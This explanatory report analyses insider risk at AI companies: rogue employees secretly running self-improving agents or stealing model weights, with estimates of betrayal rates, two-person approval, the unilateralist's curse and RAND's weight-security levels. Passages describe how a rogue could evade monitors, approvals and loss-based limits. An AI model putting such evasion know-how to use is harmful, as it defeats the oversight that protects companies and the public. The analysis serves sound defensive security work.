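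A government or a large company could fill these gaps. Clymer and colleagues warn that thieves could use stolen AI software to build more powerful systems without first assembling a team of talented researchers. They add that a leaked system might become extremely dangerous only after months or years of further improvement. A lone thief with rented chips is a much smaller worry, at least while hardware stays scarce. Controls on copying the weights therefore matter most against insiders backed by a state or a rival company.

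### Would the improvement speed up or stall?

Even if a rogue employee had everything in place, each round of improvement might come faster or slower than the last. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or helps to manufacture more of them. The employee could use only the software loop, because they could not build a chip factory in secret. This risk therefore depends on whether AI could keep improving through software alone, on a fixed number of chips.

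Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that it could. Their argument depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But good ideas get harder to find, and each doubling of total effort takes twice as much work as the one before. If r is greater than 1, the AI workforce more than doubles during each doubling of effort, so the next one takes less time. If r is less than 1, each doubling of effort takes longer than the last.

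Each round takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the previous one. If the first round takes six months, the sixth takes three months with r at 1.2 and a year with r at 0.8. A fairly small difference in r therefore determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and that difference is hard to detect with the available data. Eth and Davidson conclude from past gains in efficiency that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. But companies made those gains while adding both researchers and chips, and it is hard to work out how much the researchers would have achieved without the extra chips.

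The main objection to the argument is that researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use computing power, which is limited. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, a startup that makes training data for automating software engineering, said in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that automating the research effort would be useful but "by itself, it's not going to drive this enormous capabilities progress". He also said that AI was very far from doing even fairly simple software tasks alone. That is no longer true, but his point about computing power doesn't depend on it. Tom Davidson told Transformer that limited computing power was the strongest objection to his own view.

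Eth and Davidson name two bottlenecks: training a system from scratch takes months, and improving algorithms often requires experiments that use a lot of compute. They say there may be ways around both. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for training runs and experiments in the past, so the same number of chips can test more and more ideas. This works if results from small experiments also hold for large models. Some methods may help only at a large scale, in which case a researcher with few chips would never discover them.

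Data could be another limit. Erdil and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan both think that AI systems will need a lot of information from the real world that they can't get by reasoning. Davidson thinks this is less likely to limit AI research, because the companies produce much of the relevant data when their staff run experiments. This helps an insider, who has access to that data, more than it helps a thief.

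A simple formula gives a rough idea of how these limits would affect one employee. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) borrows it from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In this formula, the pace of software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45. If a rogue employee could somehow direct agents equal to the company's entire research staff but had only 1% of its research chips, they would progress at about an eighth of the company's pace. In two months, perhaps as long as ByteDance took to discover its intern's alleged sabotage, they would achieve what the company achieves in about a week. If they also had only 1% of the labour, two months of their work would match about 14 hours of the company's.

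Nobody has tested the formula on such a small share of a company's chips, and it may fail if AI becomes much better at research. It still suggests that an ordinary researcher with a small allocation could not currently improve AI faster than their employer. A senior executive might do better, since someone who could redirect half the chips, again with a full workforce of agents, would progress at almost three quarters of the company's pace. Hundreds of people would notice the missing chips, but they might assume that the executive's order was legitimate.

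### The evidence from late 2026

The companies' accounts of how much AI is speeding up their research disagree. Google DeepMind said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and it credited the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term loosely, to mean AI helping to build its successors. Both statements could be true if progress is getting harder and AI is doing more of the work of keeping up the old pace. That would be useful to Google, but it would not be close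 to runaway self-improvement.

The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a METR team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on the method of analysis, and it falls to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. Outsiders can't check all of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

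Two critics accept that Anthropic sped up but doubt that AI was the main cause. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has an incentive to give them more chips for experiments. When he counts those chips, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's speedup came in late 2025 and may be the same one-off gain arriving later. If so, its pace should now level off, whereas it should keep rising as the models improve if AI is the cause. Another year of data should help show which explanation is right.

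Davidson took the findings as moderate evidence for his own side. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he divides the feedback loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He became much more confident about the first step. The doubled pace also counts against the most extreme version of the bottleneck argument, in which extra labour barely helps unless the supply of chips grows faster too. It does not rule out a more moderate version in which limited computing power caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson finds that version more plausible and thinks the question "could still go either way".

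OpenAI's figures look more dramatic. In November it published a record of how well 13 of its models predict unseen text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The usual measure is loss, which is lower when predictions are better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

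The ratio is so large partly because the earlier progress was so slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores. OpenAI's gains in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, which would explain the faster progress without any contribution from AI. This explanation fits the timing well. Cotra and Denain's analysis measures how quickly the models improved, so it can't by itself show how much of the work AI did.

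Both sides of the dispute can cite Kaplan's December paper. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities, which supports the view that software could improve without more chips. He also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on a great many chips. A rogue employee could use every algorithm the company had already discovered but would have far fewer chips for finding new ones.

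AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic, though by an uncertain amount. None of the evidence comes from one person working alone. The measured gains all come from companies with thousands of staff and very large computing clusters, so they are at best an upper limit on what a rogue employee could do today. That limit is rising, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also find that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. If a company waits for clear proof that one person could start uncontrolled self-improvement, that proof may come too late.

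### What a rogue would add to authorised self-improvement

Leading companies already say publicly that they want AI to build better AI, and they have far more chips than one impatient employee could use. An employee with 1% of the chips would be unlikely to achieve self-improvement first, and so would probably make little difference to how soon it happens. If self-improvement turns out to be dangerous even when companies are careful, stopping rogue employees won't prevent that danger.

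But a rogue employee would skip the precautions proposed for AI companies. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require leading AI companies to have risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the company, and to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss and promise not to cross them until they understood their models better and had better tools to monitor them.

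These are still proposals, and they have problems. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that loss per token is not comparable between companies, since Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't measure anything a model learns through reinforcement learning. An employee who improved an existing model through reinforcement learning might therefore never cross a limit based on pretraining loss, so a company that relied mainly on that limit might not detect the work.

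A voluntary wait would also give a rogue employee an opportunity. For two or three months the company would have a much stronger model that it was deliberately not using to build the next one. Anyone who started that work in secret would have a head start on the company. If Anthropic's pace really has doubled, 90 days now brings as much progress as six months used to. A rogue employee makes more difference at a more careful company, because there are more safeguards to skip. At a company that barely tests its own models, an unauthorised successor might be little worse than an authorised one.

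The employee would also have almost no idea what the agents were doing. Lermen estimates that an agent on current hardware can write about 1,000 tokens per second. That is about 600 million tokens a week, whereas a person reading full time at 250 words a minute would read 600,000 words. One person could read roughly a thousandth of what a single agent wrote, and nothing the others wrote. Companies have the same problem on a larger scale and rely on other AI systems to flag suspicious behaviour. These monitors are imperfect, but an employee who had switched them off to avoid discovery would have no replacement for them.

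Authorised work is not automatically safe either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders could read the company's reasoning and disagree with it, which they couldn't do with a secret run. Clymer and colleagues also want companies to tell their governments quickly when AI-driven research produces a dangerous new capability, but a company can't do that for a model it doesn't know it has.

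## Estimating how the odds change as a lab grows to tens of thousands of staff

Each additional person with access to a company's models and chips could abuse that access, and the leading companies are hiring quickly. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that Anthropic grew from 85 staff to 300 during 2023. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), citing the company's stock-market filing, puts its staff at roughly 940 at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. If it grows by the same factor over the next 21 months, it will have about 30,000 by the middle of 2028. More than four in five of its current staff joined after 2024, so few of their colleagues have known them for two years.

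OpenAI had 4,500 staff in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to two unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times (Palyekar, 2026, *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026, FT reports*). Google had about 190,000 staff and Meta about 78,000 in September 2025, but neither publishes headcounts for its AI divisions. xAI merged into the rocket company SpaceX in February 2026.

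These totals are only a rough guide to how many people could do serious damage. They include recruiters, lawyers and sales staff who can't copy a model's weights, and they leave out people at other companies who run the machines. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power while competing with it, and that Anthropic may pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing through 2029. Some of these suppliers' engineers may have physical or administrative access to hardware that holds Anthropic's models.

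AI companies don't publish how many people have sensitive access, and the number depends on what the access lets them do. At a careful company, perhaps a few dozen people can copy the weights of an unreleased model, a few hundred can change the code that trains it, and thousands may be able to set agents to work on a small research job. These are guesses, but they differ enough that a company needs a separate estimate for each act.

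### The chance of at least one rogue

Let n be the number of people with access and p the chance that a given person goes rogue in a year. Each person then has a 1 − p chance of staying loyal. If people go rogue independently of one another, the chance that all of them stay loyal is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one rogue is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 1 in 10,000, a group of 100 people has a 1% chance of containing a rogue in a given year. The chance is 9.5% for 1,000 people, 63% for 10,000 and 95% for 30,000. At first it grows almost in proportion to the number of people, and then it levels off because it can't exceed 100%. The expected number of rogues, n × p, keeps growing in proportion, from one a year for 10,000 people to three a year for 30,000.

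The risk also builds up over time. A group of 1,000 has a 39% chance of producing at least one rogue over five years, even if nobody joins.

Most attempts might fail. If n people have access, each has a chance p of going rogue in a given year, and each attempt has a chance s of succeeding, the expected number of successes in a year is n × p × s. With n at 10,000, p at 1 in 10,000 and s at 10%, the company should expect one success every ten years on average. It can lower n by giving fewer people access, p by making people less likely to turn, and s by stopping more attempts. Halving any of the three halves the expected number of successes.

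Cutting access is usually the easiest of these measures to scale. A company that reduces the number of people who can reach the weights from 10,000 to 500 removes 95% of the risk, if the 500 are no more likely to go rogue than the rest. Screening would have to identify 19 out of 20 future rogues to achieve the same reduction, and no known method comes close.

The benefit may be smaller in practice, because people who want to steal a model will try to get one of the 500 jobs with access to the weights. A foreign government that has placed an agent in the company, for example, will probably tell the agent to apply for one. So the people who keep access need closer checks than everyone else.

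### Real rates of betrayal

The 1 in 10,000 figure is only an illustration. The best long-running evidence comes from American espionage. *Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, a 2017 Department of Defense report by Katherine Herbig, covers 209 people. They include classic spies and people who leaked secrets, acted as foreign agents, broke export laws or stole commercial secrets for another country.

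To turn this into a rate, we need the number of people with access to secrets. About 5.1 million Americans had security clearances in October 2013, but the number was lower for much of the period. If it averaged three million, the 209 cases come to about one per million cleared people per year. This figure is rough, partly because some of the 209 had no clearance.

The rate varies from year to year. Herbig calls 1985 a record year, with 11 arrests for espionage. About four million people had clearances then, so the rate was about 1 in 360,000.

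These figures count only publicly known spies. According to History News Network, an earlier version of Herbig's study found 150 cases in public records and said that classified files contained more. Some spies also go unnoticed for years. John Walker, one of those arrested in 1985, had betrayed US Navy codes for 20 years. If the authorities identify only one spy in ten, the true rate is 1 in 100,000.

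AI company staff may differ from cleared staff in some ways that raise the risk of a rogue insider and others that lower it. Most have not been through a government background investigation, and the secrets they handle could be worth billions of dollars. But many are already rich, and most could leave for a well-paid job at a competitor without stealing anything.

The cases described earlier allow a second, cruder estimate. Google had about 185,000 staff between 2022 and 2025. Courts have convicted one person who took its secrets in that period, Linwei Ding, and prosecutors have charged two more former employees, Samaneh and Soroor Ghandali. Three people in four years is about 1 in 250,000 staff per year, but most Google staff never handle secrets that valuable.

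Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have worked very roughly 14,000 person-years in total since the start of 2025. Abdulrahman Alfozan, who denies spying and has not yet stood trial, is the only one of their employees among those cases. If he is guilty, the rate is about 1 in 14,000 employees per year. But a single case is very weak evidence, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 550,000.

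| People with access | p = 1 in 1,000,000 | p = 1 in 100,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 30,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

The table shows the yearly chance of at least one rogue. For theft of confidential information at an AI company, the columns for 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 seem the most plausible. Stealing weights or secretly starting a chain of self-improving models is more extreme than copying documents, so fewer people would be willing to do it, but nobody has the data to calculate the rate. A cautious company could plan for 1 in 10,000, though that is probably too high.

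Nationality is a poor basis for choosing a group with a high p to keep away from sensitive work. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, identified 1,485 spies in the United States, 184 of them born in China. It put the chance that somebody born in China would commit espionage at about 1 in 404,000 a year. This figure includes children and people with nothing to steal, so it understates the rate among Chinese-born engineers at AI companies. Even if the true rate for those engineers were forty times higher, a company with 1,000 of them would expect one spy in about ten years. To prevent that one case, it would have to exclude all 1,000, and other employees could still be spies. In the Cato data, 24% of the 276 people who spied for China were born in America.

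### The spies in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the best historical test of whether a very large organisation can keep its secrets. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, insisted on compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets and systems so that no one person can reach all of them. Most workers at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, didn't know they were helping to make a bomb.

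At least five people in the project passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. George Koval worked at Oak Ridge and later at a plant in Dayton, Ohio. Five out of 125,000 is 1 in 25,000, which makes the project look fairly secure.

At Los Alamos the proportion was much higher. If the laboratory employed an average of 1,500 people from the spring of 1943 to the summer of 1945, four spies comes to about 1 in 900 per year. Jobs there were among the most closely guarded in the country. But the Soviet Union wanted the bomb's design more than anything else in the project, and many of the young scientists and engineers who could help had grown up sympathetic to communism. An AI company should not assume that the p of its whole staff also applies to the few people who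 can reach its most valuable model.

Compartmentalisation was also weakest at Los Alamos. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, persuaded Groves to let the scientists discuss their work freely, and they held a regular colloquium on problems across the laboratory. Oppenheimer had good reason, because designing the bomb required physicists, chemists and explosives experts to solve problems together, but the open discussion also gave Fuchs a broad view of the design. AI companies face the same choice between openness and secrecy, because researchers who can't see each other's results will repeat mistakes and miss ideas.

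Even in a compartmentalized organization, some jobs require access to many compartments. Koval monitored radiation, so he had to visit many parts of the Oak Ridge site. Security engineers and system administrators at an AI company need similarly wide access to do their jobs.

Nobody caught any of the five during the war. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, after American codebreakers read Soviet messages that pointed to him. By then the Soviet Union had tested a bomb closely modelled on the American plutonium design. Hall's spying became public only in the 1990s, Koval's role in the 2000s and Seborer's in 2019. The Army did have some successes. For example, it found that Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the project in Chicago, was meeting a Soviet agent, and called him up for military duty far away.

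All five got information out, but this doesn't mean s was close to 100%. Historians know about them largely because Soviet records and messages mention them, and someone who tried to spy and failed might have left no trace. The more important difference from AI is that nobody could carry an atomic bomb out of Los Alamos. The Soviet Union needed four more years and an enormous industrial effort to use what it had learned, whereas a stolen model would be ready to run.

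### Two-person approval and the inattentive approver

A company can reduce s through two-person approval, a technical rule that an action cannot proceed until a second authorised person agrees. The rule could fail if two rogues worked together. In a company of 10,000 people with p at 1 in 10,000, the chance of two or more rogues in the same year is 26%, which seems alarmingly high for a rule that depends on there being only one.

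But a second rogue in the company helps the first only if they are the one asked to approve the request. If the system picks approvers at random, about 1 in 10,000 rogue requests will go to another rogue. With one rogue request expected per year, that would happen about once every 10,000 years.

Suppose that all the approvers are honest but busy, and that they approve one bad request in ten without understanding it. The company still expects one rogue request per year, so the chance that somebody approves one in a given year is close to 10%. On these numbers, a rogue request is a thousand times more likely to be approved through inattention than through conspiracy.

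The 10% miss rate is an assumption, since AI companies don't publish how often their approvers miss a bad request. It could easily be higher. A competent rogue will make the request look routine, and a team that approves fifty harmless requests a day will soon stop reading them. Managers also have little patience for delay when revenue per employee is as high as the $6.6 million Fried reports for Anthropic, or about $3,300 per working hour.

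The odds also depend on what happens after a refusal. If an approver who spots something odd clicks "no" and forgets about it, the rogue can try again, and has a 52% chance of getting at least one approval in seven attempts. If each refusal leads to a conversation with the security team, most rogues will get only one or two attempts.

Adding a second approver would reduce the risk from 10% to 1% only if the two review the request independently. Each may assume that the other has read it carefully, in which case the second approval adds little protection. A company may gain more by sending fewer requests for approval, so that people have time to read them.

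### When one rogue makes another more likely

All these calculations assume that rogues turn up independently, but people recruit each other, work for the same foreign intelligence service or react to the same event.

Spies often recruit relatives and friends. Julius Rosenberg recruited Greenglass, his brother-in-law. Walker's ring included his brother, his son and a friend from the Navy. Prosecutors allege that the Ghandali sisters and Samaneh's husband acted together across several technology companies. But most known American spies volunteered, so the independent model is a reasonable starting point for many cases.

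Suppose that rogues come only in rings of five and that a company with 10,000 staff averages one ring every five years. The average is still one rogue per year, but the chance of having any in a given year falls from 63% to 18% because they come five at a time.

This changes the result for two-person approval. If the system picks approvers at random from all 10,000 staff, a ring member's request goes to another member only about once in 2,500 times. If all five members work in a team of 20 that approves its own requests, the chance is 4 in 19, or 21%. Conspiracy is then about twice as likely to get a bad request approved as the mistakes of an approver who misses one in ten.

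A randomly chosen approver from a distant department may not understand the code, and so may approve whatever looks plausible. For the most dangerous actions, a sensible compromise is to require approval from one member of the requester's team and one person outside it who is qualified to judge the request and whom the requester didn't choose.

A shared ideology can lead people who have never met to act alike. Fuchs and Hall each spied without knowing about the other, but both believed that the Soviet Union should have the bomb. At an AI company, hundreds of employees might believe that powerful models should be free to all, or that the company is moving recklessly. Several of them could act in the same month without coordinating.

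Company crises can have the same effect. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to resign within days. This was an open protest, not rogue action, but it shows that nearly the whole staff of an AI company can turn against its leadership at once, and a few people that angry might do something worse than resign.

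The average p can therefore be low even if a few periods are very dangerous. Suppose p is 1 in 100,000 in nine years out of ten and about 1 in 1,100 in the tenth, which still averages 1 in 10,000. A group of 1,000 people then has a 1% chance of containing at least one rogue in a quiet year and a 60% chance in the bad one. Companies should tighten access when they announce layoffs, a merger or a deeply unpopular decision, even though managers have the least time to think about access then.

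### Honest mistakes

Some dangerous acts come from people who mean well. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, and two colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. It shows that if each person follows their own judgement, somebody will act more often than is good for the group. The three published a revised version as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016).

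The cause is a selection effect. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem in auctions, the winner's curse. The winning bidder is the one who thinks the item is worth the most, and so is the most likely to have overestimated its value. Similarly, the first person to take a harmful action is likely to be the one who most underestimated the harm.

Suppose publishing a model's weights would do 3 units of net harm. Each employee honestly tries to estimate the effect, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit. An employee would have to underestimate the harm by more than 3 units to think publishing was a good idea, and only about 1 in 740 would do so.

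| People able to act alone | Chance that someone acts when the harm is 3 units | Chance that someone acts when the harm is 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 82% |
| 100 | 13% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 74% | Almost 100% |

A company can give ten people the power to act without much danger from honest mistakes if the harm is large and obvious, but ten is already too many if the harm is only moderate. The effect of releasing or modifying an AI model is hard to predict, so the second column may often be more realistic.

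Background checks do little to prevent honest mistakes. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* suggests that when any one member of a group could act alone, the group can decide together, discuss the decision before anyone acts, or adopt a norm of deferring to the other members. The most reliable way for an AI company to do this is to use technical controls that prevent one person from acting alone.

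Critics have raised two objections to the idea. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who allow for their own fallibility suffer less from the curse. An employee who wants to publish the weights should ask why none of 1,000 well-informed colleagues has already done so. In the example above, if each of the 1,000 acted only when they estimated a benefit of at least 1.26 units, the chance that anybody published would fall from 74% to 1%. The mathematics is correct, but this helps only if every employee reasons this way, and the person most likely to act is probably someone who doesn't.

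Another post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that acting without everyone's consent usually benefits society. This is partly right, since new companies and scientific discoveries often come from people who ignored a consensus. But most of those people could do only limited harm if they were wrong. The argument is much weaker for an act that nobody can undo, such as publishing the weights of a powerful model.

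The unilateralist's curse is stronger for stopping a training run than for starting one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that technical staff as well as leaders should be able to trigger an emergency pause. If hundreds of people can pause a run, the curse predicts too many pauses. The extra pauses are acceptable because, at the rental price of $4 per chip-hour assumed earlier, an hour's pause on 100,000 chips wastes about $400,000, which is little compared with the harm of letting a dangerous run continue. A company can therefore let many people stop a run while letting very few start one alone.

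### What a larger company does better

As a company grows, it has more employees who might go rogue, but also more ways to stop them. At a start-up with 50 people, the same engineers may write the training code, run the cluster and manage everyone's passwords. A company with 5,000 can divide these jobs among separate teams, so that no one person can both read a model and send it outside the network.

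A large lab can also afford a proper security team. Keeping one desk staffed day and night takes about five people, since each works 40 of the week's 168 hours and some will be on holiday or ill. If 1% of employees work in security, a company with 1,000 staff has ten of them, enough to staff two such desks and do nothing else. A company with 10,000 has 100, who can also investigate alerts, test the defences and monitor each other.

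Hastings-Woodhouse proposes further specialists for a hypothetical US government takeover of AGI development. Her plan includes an internal audit and a team that measures catastrophic risk independently of the people who manage that risk. A small company might have nobody to spare for such a team. She also expects the technical teams to be the first to learn of a new danger. But a single national project would put the most capable models, the most chips and a very large staff in one place, where one successful insider could do more damage.

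Large companies also have more potential witnesses. If each colleague who could see an unauthorised run has a 5% chance of noticing and reporting it, ten colleagues give a 40% chance of discovery and fifty give 92%. But hiring more people doesn't necessarily increase the number who can see a particular job, and it may make each of them less likely to speak up. People in a company of 10,000 don't all know what the others are working on, as they would in a team of 15. An unfamiliar job on the cluster probably belongs to a stranger with a good reason for running it, and new employees don't yet know what is normal. People may also help a rogue without realising it, as the colleague who scanned Ding's badge may have done.

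Whether growth raises the overall risk depends on how quickly s falls. Suppose a company grows from 1,000 people with access to 10,000, and p stays the same. If one attempt in ten succeeded before, fewer than one in a hundred must succeed afterwards for the risk to fall. Better monitoring and separate teams might achieve that, but they would have to work extremely well, and a company doubling its staff every nine months may not have time to build them.

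It would be easier to keep n small while the company grows. A company with 30,000 staff that gives only 300 of them access to its most capable model has as many potential thieves as a 300-person start-up that gives everyone access, and it has a far larger security team to watch them.

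## Limiting who can copy the model weights

A model's weights are easier to protect than most secrets because they are so large. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that a leading model's weights fill terabytes of storage, so nobody can memorise them, and they are hard to move unnoticed.

The controls work best if the company starts by finding every copy of the weights, because until then it cannot count the people who can read them. It can then replace direct reading with narrower tools, require a second person's approval for whatever access remains, and limit how fast data can leave. Encryption while the model is running protects the weights from the people who maintain the machines, and logs that administrators cannot alter let the company check the other controls.

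### RAND's five security levels

People who discuss protecting weights usually use a scale from RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with guns. It defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that a company's defences could probably stop.

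| Level | Attackers the defences can probably stop | Examples of protection for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access for relevant groups of employees only; a record of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional criminals who make moderate or untargeted attempts | Storage on servers, never on laptops; logs that nobody can edit |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | A few central copies; no direct reading; approval by more than one person |
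| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; encryption in use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for models in public use |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight.

RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks that remain at that level. SL3 is the first level to cover them, along with large criminal groups, because the two cost about as much to stop. A company at SL2 may therefore be well defended against ordinary hackers and still allow any of several hundred engineers to steal the model weights. Even SL3 may not stop an employee who works for a foreign intelligence service, because that person has both an insider's access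 and a government's resources.

The levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Nobody has published figures on how many insiders a company at SL3 stops. The scale is still useful for finding gaps, because it lists specific measures a company either has or lacks.

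### Finding every copy

A model can exist in hundreds of copies. The training job regularly saves the weights in a checkpoint so that it can resume after a crash. Saving one every hour for 30 days leaves 720 checkpoints, and the last few dozen may be nearly as good as the finished model. Researchers make more copies for experiments, engineers load others onto the servers that answer customers, and backup systems may duplicate them all. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that a checkpoint is a portable copy of the model and that existing security standards do too little to control access to it.

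Some copies are stored on other companies' machines. In October 2023 OpenAI said that it shared the weights of its proprietary models only with Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Even under this fairly strict policy, OpenAI had to rely on Microsoft's staff and security. Mistral relied on a customer in the same way, and one of that customer's employees leaked a Mistral model.

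A complete list of copies prevents the easiest theft, which is taking a forgotten copy that nobody guards. Under RAND's SL2, researchers can make their own copies if the company regularly searches for them and protects each one. Under SL3, the company keeps the weights in a few central places and researchers can't make more copies. They can no longer move a model to their own server, and may have to wait for a shared one. They may also resist deleting old checkpoints, which are useful for studying how a model changed during training.

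The company learns that its list of copies is wrong when a search finds a large file that isn't on it, or when the record of copies made doesn't match the copies found. Even one unlisted copy is serious, whether or not anyone stole it, because whatever allowed one researcher to make it probably allowed others to do the same.

### Counting who can read them

A company needs to know who is allowed to read each copy of the weights and who actually can. These groups often differ, because someone who can change permissions, restore a backup, fetch an encryption key or edit a program that loads the weights may be able to read them without being on any official list. RAND therefore treats changes to such code and settings as sensitive, just like opening the weights.

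The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some insisted that a company can't protect its weights unless it cuts the number drastically, for example to a few dozen at most. Others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. A company can find out how much a cut would disrupt work by checking how often people use their access. Suppose 400 people can read a model's weights but only 40 did so in the past three months. The company can remove access for the other 360 with little disruption, provided they can quickly get temporary access when they need it.

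The main drawback is slower repairs in emergencies. If only 20 people can access the weights, a fault at three in the morning may go unfixed until one of them wakes up.

Training jobs, some AI agents and the software that serves customers also need permission to load model weights, and anyone who controls one of these programs may gain its access. An agent that automatically receives all its user's permissions is a particular problem, because its task probably requires only a few of them. Under the rule of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its current task requires. This rule should apply to the agent separately from its user.

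If a company neglects to limit access to its model weights, the number of people with access will grow faster than the number who use it, and some people who changed teams months ago will still be able to open the weights.

### Replacing direct reading with narrower tools

Most people who work with a model can use it without reading its weights. At SL3, RAND recommends that even authorised staff have no direct read access, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. Staff would access the weights only through software that makes copying difficult.

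RAND suggests two designs. In one, the security team approves a short list of functions. For ordinary use, a function takes text and returns text. For fine-tuning, which means adjusting a trained model for a particular purpose, trusted researchers also get a function that runs an input through the model and another that sends corrections back through it. In the other, researchers can run any code on a sealed server that strictly limits how much data can leave.

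Approved functions need careful review, and reviewers have to consider what repeated use would reveal. RAND warns that someone could obtain the whole model by repeatedly using a function that reveals only one weight at a time.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of a standard for the highest security level, proposes stricter rules. A company would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of its network that run only code it has tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody could write and run code interactively inside an enclave. AI models could still run research experiments elsewhere on the company's protected network, but the experiments would have no direct access to the weights.

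This would be a heavy burden for researchers who study how models work internally. They often try something, look at the result and immediately try something else. If each attempt had to wait a day for testing and signing, ten attempts would take two working weeks.

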